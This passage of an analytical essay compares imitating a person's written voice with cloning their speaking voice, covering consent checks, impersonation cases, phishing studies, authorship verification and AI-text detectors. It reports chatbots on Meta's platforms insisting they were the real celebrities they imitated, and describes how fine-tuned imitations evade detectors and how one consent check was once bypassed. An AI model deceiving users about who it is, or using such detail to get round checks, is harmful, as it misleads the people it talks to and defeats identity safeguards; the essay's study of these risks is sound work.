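The novelists' cases differ from the office worker's in the kind of writing and the task. A novelist's books are edited and address the general public, while the office worker's messages change with the recipient. A model trained on all of those messages could still write to the manager in the manner meant for a friend. Having far more text doesn't explain the good results for novelists, because the researchers trained Tulathimutte's model on two books, and two typical books contain fewer words than the office worker's 200,000.

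In the novel experiment, the model was also given a summary of who was in the scene, what happened and in what order, so it only had to choose the words. Choosing the words of a 40-word email may be easier than deciding what to say. The writer has to know what the other person is referring to, whether the two of them have already discussed it, and how much to promise. Digital-twin research gives little reason to expect a model to get such decisions right from a general picture of the person.

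Fame probably matters as well. Wang and colleagues had mixed results imitating everyday authors, but they only prompted their models. Their results therefore don't show whether an adapter trained on an unknown person's messages could do as well as one trained on a famous novelist's books.

Short messages can also make an imitation easier to accept. A reader has far more chances to notice a mistake in a 450-word excerpt than in "Fine by me, thx". A poor control could produce that message, as could anyone who had seen two or three of the office worker's emails. A control that passes a test on such messages may still fail on those in which the office worker has to apologise, refuse or explain something at length.

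## How a written voice differs from a cloned speaking voice

If the office worker said "Fine by me, thanks" over the phone, a colleague would have far more clues to who was speaking than in a typed message. Every syllable carries something of the speaker's pitch, accent and timing, however ordinary the words. Software can copy those traits too, and it needs much less material to do so than to copy a written voice.

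### How speech cloning works

A typical voice-cloning system has an encoder, which turns a recording into a list of numbers called a speaker embedding, and a generator, which reads any text aloud in a speaking voice that fits the embedding. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a system small enough to run on a phone. Its encoder, a network trained to tell speakers apart, reduces a clip to 192 numbers.

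The generator works like a language model whose tokens are pieces of sound. It predicts 15 frames for each second of speech, with ten codes per frame, and a decoder turns the codes into audio. For most of its training, it predicted a clip from its transcript and another clip of the same speaker, so it learned to take the words from the transcript and the sound from the other clip.

To strengthen the likeness, the software can also run the generator without the embedding and exaggerate the difference:

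$$\ell = \ell_u + S(\ell_c - \ell_u)$$

Here ℓ_c and ℓ_u are the generator's scores for the possible next codes with and without the embedding, respectively. *S* works much like the strength α in steering. Setting *S* to 1 changes nothing, and the default is 1.5.

At two bytes per number, the embedding is 384 bytes, a fortieth the size of a three-layer steering vector. Both are small, unreadable and constant from one sentence to the next. The main difference is that the generator learned to use speaker embeddings during training, whereas a steering vector alters the activations of a model that was not trained to use one. Popp and colleagues' network, which predicts a vector from three abstracts, is a closer match for the speech encoder.

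ZONOS3-Mini also uses steering vectors, but for emotion. Clark and colleagues extracted them from recordings in various styles of speech, and the software can apply them to every frame or only to the frames of one word. For accents they trained LoRA adapters, which raised the rate of recognisably accented speech from 13% to 39%, but also word errors from 3.7% to 14.3%. The embedding sets who is speaking, and the other controls change the manner. A constant embedding works fairly well for setting the speaker because a person's vocal tract is the same in a joke and a condolence, whereas the office worker's choice of words differs between the two.

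Some systems use the sample itself instead of an embedding. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) describes one method in which the generator receives a recording with its transcript and continues from it, much like few-shot prompting. ZONOS3-Mini can also work from raw clips, which preserve the speaker's rhythm, but software rated the results less similar to the speaker (69.8 out of 100, against 81.2 with embeddings). Real recordings of the same people scored 73.8, lower than the embedding clones, probably because a clone copies the sample while a person's speech varies between recordings. Human listeners don't agree with that ranking, as the experiments below show.

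### Seconds of speech and years of messages

In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), the cloned voice's likeness to the speaker stopped improving noticeably after about four seconds of sample audio. With the Turkish system in *Alania-2* (2026), likeness rose from 0.56 at five seconds to between 0.64 and 0.67 at 20 to 30 seconds, but much longer samples made the speech unintelligible. Clean audio matters more than extra length. Loud background noise made the system skip 29% to 49% of the words.

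At an ordinary speaking rate, four seconds contain about ten words and 30 seconds about 75. Ten words of the office worker's prose could be almost anyone's. Few-shot prompting also works from small samples, but with mixed results. The text imitator in *Who are you?* could search 434,085 messages from more than a decade of conversations. Extra text also keeps helping for much longer, at least for recognising an author. In *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), two new methods performed best when the questioned and known texts were each about 9,500 tokens long, the maximum tested.

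The office worker's speaking voice may be easier to obtain than their messages. A voicemail greeting or a clip from a recorded meeting could be long enough to clone the voice from. The columnist may seldom appear on air, so their writing could be easier to obtain than recordings of their speech.

### How well each signal identifies a person

Researchers often summarise verification tests by the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the cut-off is set so that the program accepts the wrong person as often as it rejects the right one. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of 0.87% and 0.39% for two systems on a standard speech benchmark. For writing, *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 50 methods on texts in ten languages, and the best had a rate of 7.6%. The lowest rate was 10.4% for texts of one to ten tokens and 4.8% for texts of more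 than 500 tokens.

If those rates held in a search through 100,000 strangers, the better speech system would wrongly accept about 390 of them and the text system about 7,600. The true gap could be smaller, because Huang and colleagues used general language models and embeddings without training them on the task, and a specialised program might do better. It could also be larger, because many of their comparisons were easy. A Korean post and a German review, for example, are unlikely to share an author. On the harder task of finding another text by the same author among 21,808 candidates, the best model ranked one in its top five only 26% of the time.

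Yang and colleagues argue that even a speaking voice, unlike a fingerprint, changes with mood, tiredness, illness and age, and that two people's ranges can overlap. They also warn about low error rates with an example from 1962, when Lawrence Kersta, who promoted identifying speakers from visual charts of their speech, reported 99.65% accuracy. In a later study of 34,996 comparisons, examiners working in conditions closer to real cases made false identifications about 6% of the time and missed true matches about 13% of the time. Today's programs are much better than those charts, but they may also be less accurate on a bad phone line than on benchmarks.

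### What listeners and readers notice

In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) tested 1,290 listeners on real and cloned speaking voices of 100 American public figures. Listeners heard two recordings at a time, averaging about 12 seconds each, and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The real recordings came from interviews and podcasts, and the clones came from Cartesia Sonic 3, a commercial system. When the speakers differed, they were of the same sex, age bracket and broad accent group.

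| Second recording | Listeners who said "same" |
|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| A different recording of the same person | 69% |
| A clone of the same person | 59% |
| A different person | 26% |
| A clone of a different person | 27% |

The 59% is better than it looks, because listeners accepted the real speaker only 69% of the time. On a scale from a recording of a different person to a second recording of the real speaker, the clones scored about three-quarters of the way up. Some of the remaining gap may have nothing to do with sound, because the clones read random podcast sentences while the real speakers talked in their own words. Tang and Groh used only one cloning system for these results, and ten very active listeners supplied 30% of the judgments in the whole dataset.

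Sounding like a particular person differs from sounding human. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested both in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. Listeners matched clones to the real speaker about 80% of the time, but correctly recognised a voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people who heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls did worse than chance at telling artificial voices from human ones.

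Most of Tang and Groh's judgments came from listeners who couldn't name the speaker. In *Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information*, listeners who were familiar with the speaker were 81% accurate at judging whether two real recordings came from the same person, compared with 69% for unfamiliar listeners. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a partner or friend might also detect a clone that fools strangers, but all the listeners in that study were strangers to the speakers.

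Familiarity seems to help readers too. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), five strangers chose some imitated replies at least as often as the person's real ones, whereas seven acquaintances chose the real ones most often. With so few judges, this is only a hint. Friends did less well in *Who are you?*, which used groups of three who knew one another well. One person chatted by text with the other two, one of whom was imitating the other. The questioner identified the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Those who got it wrong were 72% confident on average. The rules made the task harder by banning personal questions unrelated to the set topic.

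### Live use and the missing words

Both kinds of copy can be used in conversation. ZONOS3-Mini produces its first sound in 85 milliseconds on a data-centre chip and in under 800 milliseconds on a Pixel 9 phone. The text imitator in *Who are you?* took about 25 seconds to reply, including deliberate pauses and simulated typing. People expect to wait for a typed answer, and players rarely mentioned response times when they explained their guesses.

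A cloned speaking voice reproduces how a person sounds, but someone still has to supply the words. The operator can type them or have a language model write them. If a model writes them, a colleague might hear an office worker's exact tone delivering a chatbot's phrases. A control for the written voice would make the phrasing more like the person's own, and impersonators can combine it with the cloned speaking voice. The match would be imperfect because people don't talk the way they write. For example, a control made from a columnist's work would produce sentences that hardly anyone says aloud.

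### Consent recordings

Companies that clone speech have a legal reason to ask permission. Two voice actors sued Lovo, for example, in *Lehrman v. Lovo*. Several companies now require a recording of the speaker agreeing. OpenAI limits cloning from recordings to approved customers, who must supply a sample of up to 60 seconds and a second recording in which the speaker reads a fixed statement beginning "I am the owner of this voice and I consent". If the two recordings come from different speakers, the system rejects them. Microsoft's *Add voice talent consent to the professional voice project* describes a similar check.

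Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* adds a single-use phrase to the consent statement, so an old recording won't work. Speechify used to check only the words, so an account holder could read the phrase on someone else's behalf. A change to its *API*, the interface other programs use to access the service, added a comparison of speakers. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* explores a "voice consent gate" that would allow cloning only after the speaker has said they agree.

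These checks have limits. Tang and Groh expect that a bank's speaker verification would accept many clones, so a match doesn't prove that the person was there. Someone who downloads a model such as ZONOS3-Mini and runs it at home can also clone a voice without going through a service that would run the checks. Still, a consent recording takes less than a minute and stops the simplest kind of misuse.

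The same check would be useless for text, because a fixed sentence sounds different from each speaker but looks the same whoever types it. A service could instead ask for a statement in the person's own words, but OpenAI's English statement is 21 words long, and the best error rate in *AuthBench* for texts of roughly that length was 7.8%. Someone could also have a language model write the statement in the person's style, using the same samples that need the person's permission.

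It is also harder for a service to know when to ask for verification with text. Someone who uploads a recording to a cloning service plainly wants a clone, but people often paste other people's emails into chat assistants to summarise or answer them. A service could require users to log in to the account the texts came from, but this wouldn't prove that they wrote the texts, since an employer could log in to an office worker's account.

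### Is a written voice the weaker identifier?

For software comparing short samples, it probably is. For people, it depends on what they have read and heard.

For a reader who knows hundreds of a columnist's pieces but has never heard the columnist speak, the written voice is the stronger identifier. If someone phoned this reader and claimed to be the columnist, the reader could not verify the claim from the sound of the voice, but might well spot a forged column.

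The claim fits the office worker better. A close colleague might recognise the worker's voice from a few spoken words, but would accept a typed "Fine by me, thx" mainly because it came from the right account and answered the question.

Suppose a woman receives a text from an unknown number: "Hi Mum, lost my phone, can you ring me on this?" If her son has always called her "Mam", she can tell from that one word that he didn't write it. If he does write "Mum", the match is almost no evidence that the text is his, because millions of other people write it too. In a message this short, it is much easier to rule a writer out by style than to confirm one. Hearing the same sentence in what sounds like his voice would be better evidence, though not conclusive. *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices* notes that people recognise even familiar speakers less reliably when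 the sound is filtered or distorted, as it might be on a poor phone connection.

A mother unsure whether a text came from her son could ask about something only the family knows, but someone who has his old messages might find the answer there. Calling his usual number would be safer, because if he answers and still has his phone, she doesn't need to judge the text's style.

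## Impersonation and the other harms

Impersonation means causing someone to believe that a text comes from a person who neither wrote nor authorised it. A stranger who sends the "Hi Mum" text and convinces a mother that her son wrote it has impersonated him, even if the message sounds nothing like him. A name and a plausible excuse may be enough to convince her. Even a near-perfect copy of the columnist's prose is not impersonation if every reader knows where it came from.

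### Labels, jokes and permission

An imitation labelled as not written by the named person can become impersonation if someone forwards it without the label. A parody can too, if someone forwards it to people who don't get the joke.

A chatbot that imitates a real person can also contradict its own parody label. In August 2025 Reuters found dozens of flirtatious chatbots on Meta's platforms that imitated celebrities, including Taylor Swift and Anne Hathaway, without their permission. Meta's spokesman said the characters were acceptable if they were labeled as parody, and many were. But during testing the bots often insisted that they were the real people, according to the full report in KSL's *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*.

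In authorised delegation, a person lets someone or something else write for them. Ghostwriting is the familiar form, and some self-help authors now sell access to chatbots of themselves. Gizmodo reports that the spiritual teacher Gabby Bernstein charges $199 a year for one based on 20 years of books, lectures and workshops. A customer who thinks Bernstein types the answers is mistaken, but she did authorise them. Permission has limits. An office worker who lets a control answer meeting requests hasn't authorised it to hand in their notice, and an employer can't give that permission for them.

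### Harms that need no deception

Attributing advice to a real person can harm them even when everyone knows a machine wrote it. Grammarly's Expert Review, which the University of Ottawa has discussed, attached the names of real writers to AI-generated advice. The person named may take the blame for bad advice they never gave, and users may trust the advice more because of the name.

A publisher could also openly sell novels written by a model in a living author's style, since the raw text costs little to generate and readers in one study preferred such imitations to those written by people. The author could lose sales, and so could ghostwriters and lesser-known novelists whose books nobody copied. But the readers in the study saw only short excerpts, so the lost income is still a prediction.

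A private simulation of a former partner, like those people made with "ex.skill", harms that person even when only its maker uses it and nobody is deceived, because the maker goes on using their intimate messages after the relationship has ended. The maker can also have the simulation agree to things the real person refused, and the former partner may never find out about it.

Simulations of the dead raise a different problem, since the person can't object and relatives may disagree about whether a simulation is comforting or unbearable. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* describes startups that build these simulations from emails, photos and recordings. A simulation could also harm its user by making the loss harder to accept.

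A company can use an employee's messages and documents to replace that employee, as users of COLLEAGUE.SKILL joked and feared. Even if everyone in the office knows that the replies come from a skill file, the employee still loses bargaining power, and the remaining colleagues have to deal with the skill file's mistakes.

### Did the impersonators use a personal corpus?

The best-known political case is the impersonation of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. In mid-June 2025, someone created an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov". The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. At least two received voicemails, and one received a text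 inviting them to talk on Signal. According to the cable, the impostor was using AI-generated text and speech, probably to gain access to information or accounts.

An official told the Associated Press that the hoaxes had failed and were "not very sophisticated" (Lee, 2025, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*). WKAR's radio interview *An AI imposter is pretending to be Marco Rubio* (2025) claims in its introduction that the impostor copied Rubio's written voice as well as his speaking voice. None of these accounts mentions a personal corpus. The impostor wouldn't have needed one to write an invitation to talk on Signal, and a model would probably have learned something of Rubio's public style in training.

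Lee also describes an earlier case in which someone posed as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The messages didn't come from Wiles's number, but the sender seemed to have obtained the contacts from her phone. Those contacts may have mattered more to the impersonation than knowledge of how Wiles writes.

The Meta chatbots used celebrities' names and images, and Reuters didn't mention a collection of anyone's writing. A Meta employee made at least three of the celebrity bots, along with bots of invented characters. Users had interacted with that employee's bots more than 10 million times.

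A user of Character.AI, a site where people create and talk to chatbots, made one of Jennifer Crecente, a teenager murdered in 2006. IBTimes UK's *Father Slams Character.AI After Murdered Daughter Was Unknowingly 'Resurrected' As A Chatbot* says the chatbot used her name and yearbook photo and falsely claimed that she had knowledge of journalism. Nothing suggests that the user had any of her writing. Her father found the chatbot through a Google alert. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he recalled looking for a button to make it stop. He was harmed even though he knew at once that it wasn't his daughter.

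Ordinary people have been victims too. James Florence, a Massachusetts man, used the chatbot platforms CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI to impersonate a university professor and invite men to her home for sex, according to The Guardian's *A man stalked a professor for six years* (2025). He gave the bots personal and professional details about her. The U.S. Department of Justice counted 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms that he used to harass and impersonate his victims. He was sentenced to nine years in prison. Prosecutors said he had also hacked into victims' accounts (*Plymouth man federally sentenced for cyberstalking*), so he may have had some of their messages, but the reports don't describe him using them to copy anyone's style. The men who talked to the bots were strangers, so the impersonation relied on the professor's address rather than her written voice.

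By contrast, a chatbot of the psychologist Martin Seligman was clearly built from a personal corpus. A Politico article reproduced on downes.ca says that a former student's team spent two months feeding Seligman's writings into AI software, originally without permission. The bot's prose read like a "folksier" version of Seligman's speech. Nobody was fooled, though. The former student told Seligman about the bot, and Seligman shared it with friends and family, including his wife, who was "blown away". If there was any harm, it was that Seligman had no say in whether the bot should exist.

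None of the deceivers in these cases is known to have had a corpus, and the one team that had one deceived nobody. Public reports may miss impersonators who used a corpus, especially if they succeeded. People have also imitated private messages without software. Gupta and Ishihara cite the Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl cases, in which the perpetrators sent text messages in their victims' style to mislead investigators.

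### Will cheap capture increase fraud?

The argument that it will has five premises:

1. Impersonators can get the texts they need.
2. Turning those texts into a control is cheap.
3. The result is good enough to convince the recipient.
4. Fraud is limited today by how hard it is to copy a written voice.
5. Recipients and institutions won't change how they check messages.

**Getting the texts** is easy for some impersonators. *Panza* (2024), which presents a system for writing emails in its user's style, warns that an attacker could use emails received from the victim or posted on public mailing lists. Former partners and colleagues may have thousands of messages. A stranger usually has only public writing, which may be a poor guide to how the person writes to a friend. A stranger could hack into the person's email to get private messages, but could then also write from the real account in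 an existing conversation. Recipients would believe such a message largely because it came from that account, whatever its style.

Researchers have also built deceptive emails from public social media data, as in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026). Phishing messages are meant to trick people into opening a link or giving up information, and spear phishing targets a particular person. Spear phishing usually requires facts about the recipient, whereas persona capture requires writing by the supposed sender. Evidence that those facts are easy to find doesn't show that the sender's writing is also easy to find.

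The cost is low, at most about $43 for the office worker, and a smaller corpus might be enough. *Panza* fine-tuned models on as few as 25 emails, and their average score for word overlap with the real emails was about 90% of the score from the full collection. With 75 to 100 emails, the difference almost disappeared.

But a fraudster will compare this with the cost of a scam that copies nobody's voice. One template can serve for a million recipients, while copying a thousand executives requires a thousand collections of emails. Gupta and Ishihara expect wrongdoers to prefer simple methods, such as the prompts that mostly failed in their tests. Low prices matter more to someone like Florence, who targets a few victims and is willing to spend years on them.

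**The likeness** may be good enough even for people who know the writer. In another part of the *Panza* study, people judged replies supposedly written by someone they knew. They were told that a computer had generated some of them, and marked each one as credible or suspicious. The results cover five authors, with five emails of each kind per author:

| Source of the emails | Marked suspicious |
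|---|---|
| The author | 6 of 25 |
| Model trained on 80% of the author's emails | 7 of 25 |
| Model trained on 75 of the author's emails | 8 of 25 |
| Same model without this training | 16 of 25 |

The trained models came within one or two emails of the real author. With so few emails, that could be luck, and the judges varied widely. One rejected all five emails from the model with the most training data, while two others accepted all five. The task was also easier for the models because each email followed instructions based on something the author had really written. A fraudster has to ask for something the person wouldn't normally ask for, such as a payment to a new account, and matching the person's style doesn't make that request less strange.

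The argument is weakest on **whether style limits fraud today**, because many deceptive messages work without imitating anyone's writing style. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 54% of recipients clicked on a link in personalised emails written by AI. Emails by human experts did equally well, while the rate for control emails was 12%. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared human and AI emails within an educational organisation, including messages from a supervisor to staff, and the two worked about equally well. Neither result depended on copying how a particular sender writes.

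Smalley (2026), in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, describes a campaign of more than a million emails in which attackers posed as company executives, included forged conversations with a supplier, and requested payments of nearly $50,000. The emails' highly uniform templates suggest that nobody had copied each executive's style. Microsoft couldn't establish how much of the material AI had written.

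Publishing scams rely on flattery rather than on imitating a person's writing. *How Those Personalized Generative AI Scam Emails Are Built* (Strauss, 2026) reports that writers' inboxes are full of emails, some from fake editors, that seem to show first-hand knowledge of their books. In October 2026 the researcher Russ Poldrack received one in the name of the bestselling author David Epstein. It opened with "Hi, Poldrack" and praised Poldrack's book. Poldrack replied in earnest, even though nothing in the messages could only have come from Epstein, according to an analysis by Claude quoted in *Digging into an AI-enabled author scam* (Poldrack, 2026). Later messages sounded so much like AI that Poldrack contacted Epstein's office, which confirmed the fraud. A better imitation might have kept the conversation going for longer.

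The best evidence that style matters comes from Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*. They asked 180 working Americans for details about their jobs, had GPT-4o write phishing emails based on those details, and showed each person about eight. Participants said they would open the link 31.9% of the time when an email used only the name of their workplace, and 43.0% of the time when GPT-4o also had their name, job, responsibilities, a coworker's name and a shared project. Participants knew the emails were simulated phishing, so these figures don't predict what they would do at work.

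When participants explained their judgments, they mentioned style as often as personal relevance. Style counted against a message slightly more often than in its favour (174 mentions to 152). They distrusted excessive flattery, stock phrases and greetings that nobody in their workplace would use. Most of this concerns workplace conventions rather than one person's habits. None of the emails were written as if from the coworker the participant had named, so nobody could compare the style with that of someone they knew.

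None of these phishing experiments isolates the effect of copying the sender's style. To do that, researchers would have to change only the style, keep the sender's name, the request and the personal details the same, and test recipients who know the sender's writing. *Panza* comes closest, because all its models answered the same kinds of instructions and training on the author's emails roughly halved the number marked suspicious. But judges marked an email suspicious when they thought a bot had probably written it, so the trained models may have done better mainly because they sounded less like a chatbot. The judges also only had to say whether they believed an email, not act on it.

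Copying a person's written voice would probably add little to what fraudsters can already do when the recipient doesn't know the supposed sender. It could add more when the recipient knows the supposed sender well and the deception takes several messages, but no experiment has measured how much.

Checks have been slow to change in some places. The FBI warned in May 2025 that people were impersonating senior US officials by text and cloned speech. In its December update, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), the FBI said this had been happening since 2023 and that the targets included officials' relatives and acquaintances. A better imitation would matter most with relatives and acquaintances, because they are the most likely to notice a wrong phrase.

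Personalisation may also make people less likely to report a suspicious email, which can protect the whole company, and more likely to just delete it, which protects only them. Among participants in Francia and colleagues' study who didn't choose to open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% to 28% as the personal details increased, while the share who would just delete it rose from 14% to 20%.

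Still, the most useful checks don't depend on style. A clerk can call the executive on a known number, or a company can require a second person to approve payments. *Panza* recommends digital signatures, which let the recipient's software confirm that a message came from the holder of a particular key. Signatures wouldn't help if an attacker had taken over the account and the key with it. People also notice when a request arrives through the wrong channel. Participants in Francia and colleagues' study mentioned the channel 62 times, 58 of them as a reason for suspicion. One such reason was a document link sent by email when the office shares documents in Teams.

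Companies can make such checks compulsory, though they take time. Friends and families have no staff to do the checking, and someone who phones a friend to confirm every message may soon annoy that friend.

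## Detecting imitated writing

Software can check every message without anybody having to make a phone call. But asking whether a message is fake raises three separate questions, and each needs its own tool:

| Question | Tool | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did a machine write this? | AI-text detector | Whether the person named approved it |
| Did the person named write this? | Authorship verification | Who did write it, and whether they had permission |
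| Which control produced this? | The AI provider's logs | Whether the person named had agreed to the control |

None of these tools detects whether a person approved the writing sent in their name. If the office worker uses a control to draft a reply, then reads and sends it, a detector would correctly label the reply machine-made, but the reply isn't a forgery. If a colleague types a false message by hand and signs it with the office worker's name, the message is a forgery, but a detector should label it human-written.

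Style can sometimes reveal which model wrote a text. Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier to sort product reviews into seven groups, one for human customers and one for each of six models. It was right about 87% of the time, even though every model had instructions to write like a particular customer. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the company whose model wrote a text, without a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For eight other companies, no model tested was right more than 35% of the time. Even knowing the model doesn't reveal which control was used, because thousands of people can make controls for the same model.

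### How authorship verification works

A verification program first turns each text into numbers. Some programs count features such as function words, punctuation marks or short strings of characters, and others use an authorship embedding. The program then measures how close the questioned text is to the person's known writing. Many programs also compare the questioned text with other people's texts, because texts of the same kind, such as office emails, can look alike even when different people wrote them.

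The simplest way to decide whether two texts have the same author is to set a cut-off for the distance between them. In Gupta and Ishihara's data, the average distance was 0.197 between two reviews by the same customer and 0.371 between two by different customers, and the cut-off was 0.265. The two groups overlap, so any cut-off will accept some texts by other people and reject some genuine ones.

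Forensic linguists, who analyse language as evidence, often prefer a likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{same author})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{different authors})}$$

Suppose a suspicious email gets a score that turns up in 20% of comparisons between the office worker's own emails, but in only 2% of comparisons with other people's. The ratio is 10, so the score is ten times as likely if the office worker wrote the email. Whether they probably wrote it also depends on the other evidence:

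$$\text{odds afterwards} = \text{LR} \times \text{odds beforehand}$$

If the odds were 100 to 1 against the office worker beforehand, they are still 10 to 1 against.

The denominator of the ratio is usually based on other people writing as themselves. Someone imitating the office worker will get high scores more often than those people do, so the ratio can overstate the evidence when the alternative is an imitator.

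Imitators make mistakes that an expert can find. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie and then posed as her in emails to her family and friends for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but forensic linguists found that he used them for a different grammatical purpose.

### Prompted imitations against forensic software

In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini tested whether GPT-4o could do better. They gave it samples of a target author's writing and a text by somebody else, and asked it to rewrite that text as the target. They used three collections:

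- **Enron emails:** 345 texts by 76 employees.
- **BOLT:** 3,716 texts by 46 people, taken from phone messages and online chats.
- **Twitter:** 10,933 texts by 60 users in the UK.

All the imitations in a collection were rewrites of the same source text, so differences between them came from the attempted style. The results for each collection therefore depend on a single source text.

The researchers tried four kinds of prompt. The simplest was a one-sentence instruction. Another had GPT-4o write its own detailed instructions first. A third told it to act as an expert mimic and gave it a checklist of linguistic features. The most elaborate had it draft several plans and texts and vote for the best.

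The study then ran six verification methods on the results. N-gram tracing looks for shared strings of nine characters. The Ranking-Based Impostors method checks whether a text is closer to the target's writing than to that of similar authors. LambdaG models how a person arranges function words. For these three, software replaced most content words with grammatical labels, so the comparison depends less on what the texts are about. The other three, AdHominem, LUAR and STAR, are neural networks that take the full text as input.

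The methods rejected the vast majority of the imitations. STAR's rejections were the most confident, while AdHominem's scores were close to neutral. Confidence was lowest for emails and highest for tweets. No prompt had a consistent advantage, and the elaborate prompts did no better overall than the single-sentence prompt.

Zeng and Nini don't give plain error rates. They report how much each method's rate of correct rejections changed when it faced GPT-4o instead of real people:

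$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{R_{\text{people}} - R_{\text{GPT-4o}}}{R_{\text{people}}}$$

LambdaG and Ranking-Based Impostors lost a little accuracy on all three collections. STAR and LUAR improved on all three, and LUAR's rejection rate for Enron emails rose by 69%. Since a rejection rate can't exceed 100%, LUAR must have started at 59% or lower, which means it wrongly accepted at least 41% of the genuine emails by other employees. N-gram tracing improved by 40% on the same emails, so it must have started at 71% or lower. These methods were good at rejecting GPT-4o but weren't especially good at telling Enron employees apart.

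They were probably responding in part to signs of machine writing. GPT-4o's texts had a more varied vocabulary and less repetition than the real authors' texts. *PersonalBench* found a similar pattern with 50 bloggers and another model. On LUAR's similarity scale, two sets of posts by the same blogger averaged 0.756, and sets by different bloggers averaged 0.626. Prompted imitations scored only about 0.50 against their targets, so they were less like the target's posts than another blogger's posts were on average. If machine traits cause the rejection, the same software might also reject a genuine email that the office worker had asked a chatbot to polish.

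### What fine-tuning could change

Those results may not apply to fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning can remove the machine traits, as it did in the literary imitations that Pangram mostly classified as human. Without those traits, a verification program that relies on them could reject an imitation only for failing to match the author's writing.

Zeng and Nini left out fine-tuning because they thought it needed substantial data and resources. But fine-tuning a control for the office worker would take few resources.

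The most closely related tests don't settle the question. When Popp and colleagues' shared adapter imitated an author, a program could name that author almost as often as it could name the author of a real abstract. But choosing the most likely name from a list is easier than deciding whether a particular person wrote something, and the program could often identify the author from the topic alone. Gupta and Ishihara cite an earlier study in which attacks designed to defeat verification succeeded up to 78% of the time, but that figure doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning on one person's texts.

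Better methods may help both imitators and investigators. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique that improved imitation and also raised accuracy at identifying authors by up to 29% over the best existing method. The technique first trains a temporary adapter on neutral statements of what an author's texts say. It then finds the directions in the activations that this adapter relies on most and blocks them while training the final adapter, which therefore has to learn more from style.

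### AI-text detectors facing a personal style

In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how AI-text detectors handle fine-tuned imitations. They trained LoRA adapters for three small models on seven authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. Each model continued a real passage from its first 30 tokens, and seven detectors scored the continuations and the real passages.

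The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a detector gave a machine-written text a higher machine score than a human-written one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | ChatGPT, general texts | Qwen3-4B, imitating authors |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 99.0 | 8.7 |
| Log-Likelihood | 93.8 | 9.2 |
| Lastde | 97.5 | 62.6 |
| Entropy | 26.4 | 76.2 |
| Average of all seven | 86.6 | 32.3 |

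When tested on the imitations, Fast-DetectGPT usually rated the real author as the machine. Most of these detectors rely on human writing being more varied than a model's, but the imitations could be more varied and less coherent than the originals. Reversing the verdicts would have worked well, but only for someone who already knew that the text might be this kind of imitation. The two columns also differ in the model and the type of text, so imitation may not explain the whole change.

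These seven detectors apply a fixed formula. Detectors that learn from examples can do well after training on personalised text, but Gao and colleagues found that they didn't generalise well to other kinds of writing.

Commercial detectors have trouble with imitations too. Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on human writing, AI text from a basic prompt, and AI text in a specific author's style. All three caught nearly all the basic AI text but missed far more of the imitations, and scientific writing was the hardest to flag, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI counted a "Mixed" verdict as a miss rather than a partial success, which makes Pangram and GPTZero look somewhat worse.

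The best detectors now work very well on ordinary AI text. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none. The researchers used essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and similar writing, but didn't build the collection around imitations of individuals, so the 97% may not hold for such imitations.

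Desai and colleagues also asked models to judge separately who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. When a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote the prose, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as human 99% of the time. This doesn't distinguish an authorised draft from a fraudulent one, because a fraudster who tells a control what to ask for has also supplied the ideas.

The office worker's contacts would also have trouble using detectors because the messages are short, averaging 40 words. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) audited three commercial detectors and found that the tools lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth.

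People vary widely in how well they can spot AI text without software. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports on 1,790 judgments of 300 articles. Readers who rarely used language models were poor at spotting AI text and overconfident in their judgments, while five people who often used the models for writing did well.

### Other genres, old samples and AI help

Verifying authorship gets harder when the known and questioned texts differ in kind or age, even if no one is imitating the writer. *When Writing Style Drifts* (Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues, 2026) presents AVShift, a test with more than 150,000 pairs of texts from a German fan-fiction site, where the same people had written stories, reviews and forum posts over 21 years.

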